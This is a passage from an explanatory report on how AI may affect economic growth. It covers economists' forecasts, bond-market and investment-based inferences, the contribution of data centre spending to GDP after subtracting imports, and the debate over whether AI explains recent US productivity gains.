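| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
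| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

By this measure, economists disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025, and O'Neill and colleagues have too.

Arithmetic partly explains this result. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20 percent or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7 percent. But the median economist thinks rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising the probability from 7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by 0.13 points. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a range of 1.6 points.

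The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17 to 60 percent. The calculation treats any effect of that disagreement on their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The conclusion is therefore well supported for rapid AI progress, but less well supported for AI progress in general.

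The sample is a more serious weakness. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, and just two of the economists were among those the researchers had classed as well known. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers for experience and location, which changed the results little, but weighting cannot correct for how interested people are in AI.

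The scenarios combine office work with robotics, so two people could assume different abilities under the same label. The rapid scenario also describes AI at the end of 2030, but the nearer growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, before such AI would fully exist. The forecast for 2045–49 is therefore more informative. In the rapid scenario, the median economist still expects growth only one percentage point above the ordinary forecast fifteen years or more after machines surpass people at most tasks.

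Finally, Karger and colleagues did not reward respondents for accuracy. They paid them by the hour or a flat fee and awarded prizes for the best written reasoning. The survey page also displayed past growth prominently, which may have drawn forecasts toward it.

### Official baselines

Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5 percent with nine official and private forecasts for 2025–29. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, including the International Monetary Fund's from October 2025 and the OECD's from September 2025. The ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8 percent. For the late 2040s they found two forecasts, of 1.3 and 1.6 percent, although their abstract gives 1.7 percent as the typical long-run baseline. At 1.7 percent, total GDP doubles every 41 years.

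In the slow scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0 percent for 2025–29, the same as the typical official baseline. The half-point difference between economists and official forecasters could therefore be due entirely to different expectations of AI.

CBO is the most explicit about its assumptions. CBO (2026) projects that potential GDP (output at full employment) will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. The American Enterprise Institute reports that these projections assume AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points. Fortune (2026) reports that this makes output in 2036 1 percent higher than without AI.

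Slower population growth more than offsets that gain. CBO halved its forecast of population growth over the next decade to 0.3 percent a year, a reduction about three times the size of the AI boost. With GDP growing by 1.8 percent a year, GDP per person would grow by about 1.5 percent and double every 47 years. CBO's forecast is therefore below the 2 percent trend even with AI included. The Trump administration expects total GDP growth of 3.0 percent.

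The OECD estimates that over ten years AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, at least four times CBO's figure.

### Long-term interest rates as a forecast

Bond prices may be a better test of what investors believe than surveys, because investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be very high if investors expected explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

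The simplest version is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ ε

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and ε measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and ε at 1. Growth of 2 percent a year then gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

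A serious risk that AI will kill everyone would also raise rates, because people save less when they think they may not live to spend the money. High rates would therefore show that investors expected something drastic, but not whether it was good or bad.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence is better than that from older studies that had to estimate expected inflation, but the bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the 10- to 20-year periods overlap heavily. None of the data comes from an economy growing at close to 30 percent.

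Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on March 31, Halperin put the 30-year American real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thinks the main cause is probably the fight against inflation, though heavy borrowing by AI companies may have contributed.

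Under the Ramsey rule, with the same values, an interest rate of 2.75 percent implies growth of 1.75 percent per person. Halperin says current rates are evidence against growth of 30 percent, or even 10 percent, in the near future. But he thinks it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5 percent growth or the usual 2 to 3 percent.

Bond prices also reveal little about explosive growth if investors consider it possible but unlikely. Suppose growth of 30 percent a year might begin in 20 years, and would otherwise stay at 2 percent. Using the same values, the 30-year real rate would be:

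| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.6% |

Interest rates rise slowly at first as explosive growth becomes more likely. A bond's payout is worth most to people if they do not become rich, so that possibility has the most influence on the bond's price. Current rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not think explosive growth within 30 years is nearly certain, but only weak evidence against the view that they give it a 10 percent chance.

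### Why rates might stay low despite fast growth

Long-term interest rates have also fallen on news about AI, although expectations of faster growth would normally raise them. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

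In the standard theory, this means that an average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or made extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, seem less likely. Neither is an obvious response to faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, and they describe several others.

Yields on safe bonds could fall even if AI speeds up growth. One possible reason is that AI could enrich shareholders while making holders of safe bonds poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Another possible reason is that faster growth would make government debt easier to repay, so investors would accept a lower yield on it.

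Chow and colleagues acknowledge further exceptions. Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable in the future, which might not happen if AI creates new goods that people badly want, or if people care mostly about their income relative to others'. Greater uncertainty about future growth also lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

These objections make low rates much weaker evidence against growth of 5 or 10 percent. They are less convincing against growth of 30 percent, because they require a large part of the population to expect little benefit from an economy that doubles every two and a half years.

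### What technology firms' investment implies

The companies building AI appear more optimistic than the bond market. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how productive AI would have to be to justify the investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together, these firms invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

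They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that in 2022 the firms were only replacing it, which implies a stock of $620 billion. If AI becomes m times as productive, firms want m times as much capital. They must buy the additional capital and then replace a quarter of the larger stock every year. Investment for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, so:

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75 × m) = 2,452

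This gives m ≈ 2.7. The AI sector produced only about 3 percent of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive raises GDP by about 5 percent. That is roughly eight times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate for TFP. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Additional GDP by 2030 | Additional growth a year, compounded |
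| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 6.8 points |

Only the moderate scenario comes from the investment figures. Adding its 0.8 percentage points to a 2 percent trend gives growth of 2.8 percent, within the range of the surveyed economists' forecasts. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent probabilities because 50 percent represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the two larger scenarios are not evidence of what the firms expect.

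Their long-run forecast of about 7 percent growth a year, a doubling every ten years, comes from share prices. In May 2026 dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1 percent of share prices. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, dividends have to grow about 7 percent a year. But companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits, so 7 percent is probably too high a forecast for the whole economy. It would also apply only once AI made up nearly all of output.

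The calculation measures what managers would have to believe for their spending to make sense, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point out that telecommunications firms laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each AI company may also be spending as if it will win most of the market, though only one can. And 44 percent of the $2,452 billion is investment in 2027, for which no company has given formal guidance.

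In the same model, fast expected growth raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because the uncertainty leads people to save more. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises by about 3 percentage points. The 30-year real yield of 2.7 percent in May 2026 is therefore equally compatible with the forecast of fast growth and with growth staying near 2 percent.

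## 2024 to 2026: data centre spending in measured GDP

Spending on AI already affects American growth figures. GDP includes the construction of a data centre as it is built, whether or not the data centre later makes anyone more productive. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

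*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that spending will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than in the American railroad, highway or telecommunications booms. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.9 percent for 2022 to 2029, below its 2.3 percent for railroads in 1865–1890. Its AI estimate covers only five large technology firms and starts three years earlier, when spending was lower.

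### How imports cancel investment

Measured by spending, GDP is:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption, investment and government spending include purchases of foreign goods, so statisticians subtract imports to leave only domestic output. An imported server adds its price to investment and the same amount to imports, so buying it leaves GDP unchanged. Paying an American firm to build the data centre that houses it raises GDP.

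Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year and nothing changes except data centre spending, three-quarters of which goes on imported equipment.

| Year | Data centre spending | Imported part | GDP | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 1,005 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 1,010 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 1,010 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −1.0% |

Firms' spending on data centres counts towards GDP every year, but it adds to growth only when it rises from the year before. If firms spend the same amount two years in a row, the boom adds nothing to growth in the second year.

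Importing AI equipment does not in itself lower GDP, because the accounts subtract the imports but also add the same purchases as investment or inventories. If firms had not bought the equipment, both entries would disappear and GDP would be about the same. Imports lower GDP only when they replace something that domestic producers would otherwise have made. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) concludes that AI investment is holding back American growth, citing an estimate by the research firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter of 2026. That conclusion does not follow from the estimate, because the 1.5 points cancel purchases already added elsewhere in the accounts.

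Imports are large because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the AI chips that Nvidia and other American companies design, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. AI-related products rose from 15 percent of American imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). These imports help explain why, in BEA's figures for the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent while GDP grew by 4.3 percent.

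### The published estimates

Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4 percent of GDP (reported in Fortune, 2025). He did not subtract imports when calculating the widely quoted 92 percent figure.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) subtracts imports of technology products from technology investment. This reduces the investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Over the nine months, net contributions averaged about 20 percent of growth. The consultancy Pantheon reached a similar result, attributing 0.3 points of the 2.5 percent average growth in those quarters to AI-related sectors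 (Fortune, 2026).

Shares of growth are particularly sensitive to imports. If the rest of the example economy had also grown by 5 in year 1, total growth would have been 10. Data centre spending of 20 would have been 200 percent of that growth before subtracting imports and 50 percent after.

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to choose which categories to include. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because the accounts don't separate business from household imports of computers, they scale the trade figures down using capital goods' share of combined trade in capital and consumer goods. They estimate that in the last quarter of 2025, AI investment added 0.75 percentage points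 to annualised growth and net imports subtracted 0.61, for a net contribution of 0.14 points. Their estimate of the net contribution for the first quarter of 2026 is 0.73 points.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, gives a much higher figure. GDP grew roughly 2 percent in total over three quarters, and Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes about 1.3 points of that to AI investment, led by software and computers. At an annual rate, the contribution would be about 1.7 points.

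In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. The BEA had raised its estimates of both since October, so the net contribution stayed close to zero.

| Estimate | Period | Subtracts imports | Contribution to growth |
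| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Yes | 0.2 to 0.6 points, annualised |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | Yes | 0.14 points, annualised |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 0.73 points, annualised |
| Slok, at Apollo | Three quarters | Probably not | 1.3 points in total |
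| Chinn, at Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Yes | About zero |

Slok's figure of 1.3 points is probably a gross contribution. The growth he describes matches the first three quarters of 2026, and a net contribution that large would be hard to reconcile with Chinn's result for the third quarter and the 0.73 annualised points for the first quarter.

Counting all software investment as AI investment overstates AI's share, because the total includes payroll systems and other programs that have little to do with AI. The effect is large because software investment is roughly three times investment in computers and needs far less imported equipment.

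Chinn's method may understate the contribution. He leaves out data centre buildings, which are mostly domestic output, and his import figures include computers that households buy. Imports can also arrive before firms install them. In the third quarter, firms imported equipment early because a new tariff was due in December. James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) attributes most of that quarter's initially reported acceleration to inventories.

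GDP may miss some American output. If Nvidia has its chips made abroad, part of their value still comes from design work in the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may not fully record the income from that work as service exports.

### Sales of AI services

A finished data centre can add to GDP by selling computing power. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, a foreign company's rental of American servers as an export, and the computing used to train a new model as investment in research. A subscription that a car maker buys for its staff is an input to making cars, so it does not add to GDP directly.

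Carpinelli and colleagues think these sales could soon add as much to GDP as the investment does. They estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Running it costs about $0.2 million, so it pays for itself in roughly a year.

This forecast depends on data centres staying full, customers paying the advertised rates, and most of the services going to final users. Large customers negotiate their own prices, and as more companies use AI, a larger share of sales will probably be inputs to other products. AI would then raise GDP mainly by making those companies more productive.

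### What growth would have been without AI

Subtracting AI's contribution from total growth does not show how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because it assumes that the workers and money used for AI would otherwise have been idle. Builders could have put up other buildings, and lower borrowing by technology firms could have made loans cheaper for everyone else. Furman made this point about his own 92 percent figure, saying that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster.

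Other investment has been weak. By Furman's figures, private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs. Factory construction fell by 22 percent.

In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) thinks competition for workers and equipment now matters more than interest rates. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they cannot find construction workers, and computer prices, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose by about 1 percentage point over the year. Many analysts attribute most of that rise to AI spending, but Baker suspects that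 investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. Deportations have also reduced the supply of construction workers, so AI may not have caused all of the weakness elsewhere.

Furman's simulation accounts for some of these effects. It uses FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the American economy. Furman first adjusts the equations so that the model reproduces history exactly. He then removes the data centre boom, defined as spending above its 2015–2022 trend, and solves the model again. The difference between the two paths is the estimated effect of the boom.

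The additional data centre spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that 75 percent of it went on imports, and the rest went on domestic output worth about 0.3 percent of GDP. In the simulation, the boom raises GDP by about the same amount, because further spending by people who earned money from it roughly offsets the effect of higher interest rates.

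Adding the rise in AI share prices brings the total to about 0.6 percent, because shareholders spend more as their wealth grows. The Federal Reserve's short-term interest rate is then about 0.35 percentage points higher than it would have been, which holds back house building and other investment.

These are effects on the level of GDP. Spread over the two and a quarter years since mid-2024, 0.3 percent is slightly over 0.1 points of growth a year, and 0.6 percent is slightly under 0.3 points. Slok's 1.3 points cover only three quarters. Both results can be correct, because Slok adds up spending in AI-related categories while Furman estimates how much smaller the economy would be without the boom.

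Furman's answer is more useful for judging AI's effect on growth, but it comes from a single model, FRB/US. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to produce small effects and handles supply chains and the financial system poorly. He also leaves out any productivity gain. On the other hand, trade data suggest that the import share could be above 75 percent, which would make the effect even smaller.

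### When spending stops rising

If data centre spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP above its old trend, GDP in Furman's model is 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028 than it would have been without the boom, only 0.15 percentage points more than the effect so far. If spending instead keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the effect reaches 0.7 percent, so even continued rapid expansion would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

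A fall in data centre investment would reduce growth. Apollo's *Macroeconomic Indicators & Trends* calculates that this investment has been rising by 0.85 percent of GDP a year and warns that it could fall as quickly. Apollo compares this with the drop in housing investment from 6.2 percent of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0 percent at the end of 2008, which made the recession of that period severe. But house building uses mostly domestic labour and materials. If three-quarters of the lost data centre spending would have gone on imports, a fall of 0.85 percent of GDP would directly cut domestic output by only about 0.2 percent.

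Lower share prices could do more damage. Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) cites an estimate that households spend 2.7 cents more for each additional dollar of share wealth, and that rising share prices caused about half of American consumption growth in 2025. At that rate, a $3 trillion loss would cut annual consumption by $81 billion, or about 0.25 percent of GDP. Chinn thinks growth would stay positive, other things equal. In Furman's model, ending the boom and erasing the gains in AI shares lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second.

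A financial crisis could make the outcome much worse. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026 the five largest technology firms will, for the first time, invest more than their operations bring in. They increasingly rely on debt and leases. If borrowers defaulted, lenders might cut credit to other businesses, an effect that FRB/US would largely leave out.

An investment boom is not evidence of a higher growth trend, because spending would have to keep rising as a share of GDP to keep growth higher. With three-quarters of the spending going on imports, adding half a point to growth every year would require data centre spending to rise by 2 percent of GDP each year. After 35 years it would take up 70 percent of GDP. If spending levels off, the boom raises the level of GDP but not its growth trend, unless the equipment makes the rest of the economy more productive.

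Some of the spending also replaces old equipment, and GDP counts that spending in full. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, a firm that spends $40 billion a year ends up with $160 billion of equipment. From then on, all its spending replaces what wears out.

The railroad boom was larger than the AI boom has been so far, but American GDP per person grew by only 1.7 percent a year from 1870 to 1900. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s coincided with faster productivity growth, but that growth slowed after 2004. Slok credits AI investment with most of recent GDP growth, but in Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* he finds no trace of AI in total factor productivity.

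## 2020 to 2026: measured productivity and how much of it is AI

American output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Economists agree that productivity growth has picked up, but they disagree about the cause. How much extra growth AI could explain depends on the baseline: growth is 0.8 points a year faster than in the weak 2010s, but only 0.1 points faster than the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

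### The latest figures

On December 8, 2026, BLS reported that output per hour had risen at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest pace since the third quarter of 2020. Its first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6 percent. Almost all of the revision came from output, because BEA had raised its GDP estimate. Output per hour would double in under 15 years if it kept growing at 4.9 percent a year, but it had grown at annual rates of only 1.4 and 2.1 percent in the previous two quarters, and was up 2.4 percent from a year earlier.

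The table lists these figures alongside TFP from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), GDP per person from BEA's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), and European data from Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026). The American productivity figures cover the nonfarm business sector.

| Measure | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
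| US output per hour | 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% | 32 |
| US output per hour | 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 |
| US output per hour | Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.3% | 30 |
| US TFP | 2007 to 2019 | 0.6% | 116 |
| US TFP | 2019 to 2025 | 1.0% | 70 |
| US GDP per person | Two years to the third quarter of 2026 | about 2.0% | 35 |
| Euro area output per hour | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | about 0.8% | 87 |

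GDP per person is growing at its old trend of about 2 percent a year. In BEA's first estimate, it was 1.8 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the later upward revision to GDP would raise that to about 2.0 percent. The year-over-year rate in the third quarter of 2025 was 2.1 percent.

In the euro area, GDP rose by 1.3 percent over the year and hours worked by 0.5 percent, so output per hour rose by 0.8 percent, a third of the American rate. European firms can buy most of the same AI models, so access cannot explain the gap, just as access to computers could not explain it in the 1990s. One year is a short period, and the longer comparison depends on the measure used. Yeh (2026), in *Understanding the Debate on the US-Europe Paradox*, finds that economists mostly accept the same facts about American and European growth but disagree about what to measure.

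The BLS estimate that productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0 percent over the year is probably too high. BLS calculates it from the corporations' costs and incomes. These corporations produce about two-thirds of nonfarm business output, so for both this estimate and the one for all nonfarm businesses to be right, output per hour in the remaining third would have to have fallen by about 3 percent. In November 2026 BLS cut its estimate of corporate productivity growth in 2025 from 2.9 to 2.1 percent.

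### Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, estimated that American productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. In his view, the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase," in which firms' earlier work on AI starts to produce measurable output (Fortune, 2026). He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

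He was writing before BLS had published a figure for the whole year. The official estimates have since changed several times:

| Published | 2025 average against 2024 average | Last quarter of 2025 against a year earlier | Last quarter of 2025, annualised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| November 2026 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

His 2.7 percent was close to BLS's first estimate of growth over the four quarters, published in March, but it was never close to the change in the annual average. On current figures, growth was 2.3 or 2.4 percent, depending on the definition, which removes about a quarter of the acceleration he described. BLS has also revised down most of the strong finish to the year, and now estimates that nonfarm output grew by 1.0 percent in the last quarter, not 2.6 percent.

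The November revision also raised productivity growth for 2024 to 3.2 percent. Growth had been 2.0 percent in 2023, and it slowed to 2.3 percent in 2025. That sequence fits poorly with his argument, in which the gains from AI were supposed to begin in 2025.

Brynjolfsson has also bet that productivity growth will average 1.8 percent in the 2020s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year so far, so the decade's average would still reach 1.8 percent if growth fell to 0.8 percent for the remaining years. But winning the bet would not show that AI was responsible, because growth from any source counts. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that he co-founded an AI consulting firm, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

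### Smaller estimates of AI's share

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), at the Federal Reserve, are much more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, but that most of the transition is still ahead.

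The annual figures give some support to doubts about AI's role. Productivity growth was already strong in 2024, when AI models were far less capable than they are now, and it did not accelerate as the models improved and more firms used them. Growth since 2022 has averaged about 2.6 percent a year on the BLS index, compared with slightly under 2 percent in the pandemic years before. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the timing is consistent with an effect from AI. But productivity fell in 2022 after its pandemic surge, and measuring from that low point makes growth in the following years look stronger than it was.

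Furman is between the two camps. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Furman had come to agree with Brynjolfsson that AI was showing up in the aggregate data. Imas had changed his mind at the same time, after a large upward revision. By November, Furman described the signs as visible "if you squint," but debatable and not large.

Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"), reports Furman's estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour rose by roughly 17 percent over that time, so AI would account for about 3 percent of the rise. Even if the whole half point came after ChatGPT's release, it would amount to less than 0.15 points a year, which is close to the Penn Wharton forecast and far below Anthropic's. Furman expects larger gains later. His preferred forecast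 is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, which would shorten the doubling time from 47 years to 28.

These positions are close, because an AI effect of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year can be real but too small to detect in figures that BLS revises by that much. Brynjolfsson's claim that AI explains a near doubling of productivity growth is the only one the revised data do not support.

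### Fewer hours or better technology

BLS splits the growth of output per hour into the effects of more equipment, the effects of a more skilled workforce, and TFP. Because TFP leaves out the first two, it should help to separate AI from the other causes. The figures are from March 2026, before the later revisions, and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Contribution in percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
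| --- | --- | --- |
| More capital per hour | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in workers' age, education and sex | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth in output per hour | 3.0% | 2.2% |

AI could raise productivity through either capital or TFP. Both contributions were smaller in 2025 than in 2024, and TFP's fell by almost half.

CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is even more sceptical. It finds that output growth hardly changed during the pickup, while firms added far fewer hours of work. The slower growth in hours was large enough to account for the whole increase in TFP growth, leaving a technology residual slightly below zero. Capital growth also slowed, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of investment in labour-saving technology unless the statistics badly undercount intangible capital, such as training and new ways of organising work.

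BLS's annual figures show the same pattern between 2023 and 2024. Output growth rose from 3.1 to 3.2 percent, but growth in hours fell from 1.0 percent to zero. The pattern continued in 2026. GDP grew rapidly, but employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter (Mutikani 2026).

Treating the fall in hours as a separate cause of higher productivity assumes that technology did not bring it about, but AI could be one reason firms needed fewer hours to produce the same output. Overhiring is a plausible alternative explanation. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that technology companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic and now blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. A company that cuts surplus staff gets a one-time rise in output per hour, an effect that would fade without any new technology.

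Mihov also calculates that TFP did not contribute to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025. BLS's figures conflict with this, especially for 2024, when TFP was the largest contributor. TFP estimates depend on how economists measure capital and account for idle equipment, so sceptics and optimists can both find a series that supports their view.

### The industries that use AI most

If AI were raising productivity, growth should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues sort American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed group is information, finance, and professional and business services, while construction, transport, utilities and hospitality are among the least exposed. Output per hour has grown faster in the most exposed group, but it also did so before generative AI, and the differences between groups have been fairly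 stable over time, so this faster growth is not evidence that generative AI raised productivity.

The information sector, which includes publishing, software, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, is an exception. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector's average since 2010 was 7.7 percent.

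Information employs only 1.8 percent of American workers, which makes the acceleration look unimportant for the total. But the St. Louis Fed's data imply that an information worker produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for about 7 percent of output. Growth there was 6 points faster than usual:

0.07 × 6 ≈ 0.4 percentage points

That is almost a fifth of the whole economy's growth in output per worker that year. If AI caused all of the acceleration, its effect on the total would already be several times Furman's estimate.

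AI probably did not cause all of the growth in measured productivity. Data centres produce a great deal of computing with very few employees, so building more of them raises output per worker even if no one works any better. The gains are also uneven. BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) shows that, within the information sector, output per hour in 2025 rose by 12.9 percent at software publishers but fell by 10.8 percent at wired telecommunications companies. Output per hour rose in only 15 of the 30 service industries covered. AI should have its earliest effects in software publishing, because programmers adopted the tools first, and the gain there is the best evidence so far that AI has changed an industry's output.

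AI probably did not drive the 2024 surge in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP rose in 13 of 21 major industries that year, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). Retail trade and agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting led the gains, and language models are unlikely to have had their first large effect in farming.

BEA economists Highfill and Samuels have tried to estimate AI's effect across industries more formally, though still indirectly, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). In their main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. They acknowledge that this result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. They also find a shift toward younger workers in industries that use AI, whereas Brynjolfsson's research found that AI was hurting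 workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. These conflicting findings about who gains and loses jobs are a weak basis for a precise productivity figure.

### Why hours saved need not become output

By late 2024, nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using AI, which had spread faster than personal computers or the internet had at a similar stage, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026). Experiments on single tasks consistently find that AI saves time. The main puzzle in the debate is why these findings don't match the national productivity figures.

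One way to estimate AI's effect on productivity is to ask workers how much time it saves them. Suppose a third of all workers use AI and each saves 4 percent of a 40-hour week, or 1.6 hours. That would save about 1.3 percent of all hours worked. If the economy produced the same output without those hours, output per hour would be about 1.3 percent higher. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, a meaningful gain but one that could easily be missed in the productivity data.

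Even this modest gain requires employees to work fewer hours or use the time they save to produce something else. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour working more slowly, training, or reading messages. The employee is better off, but measured productivity stays the same because BLS still counts the hour as worked and output has not changed.

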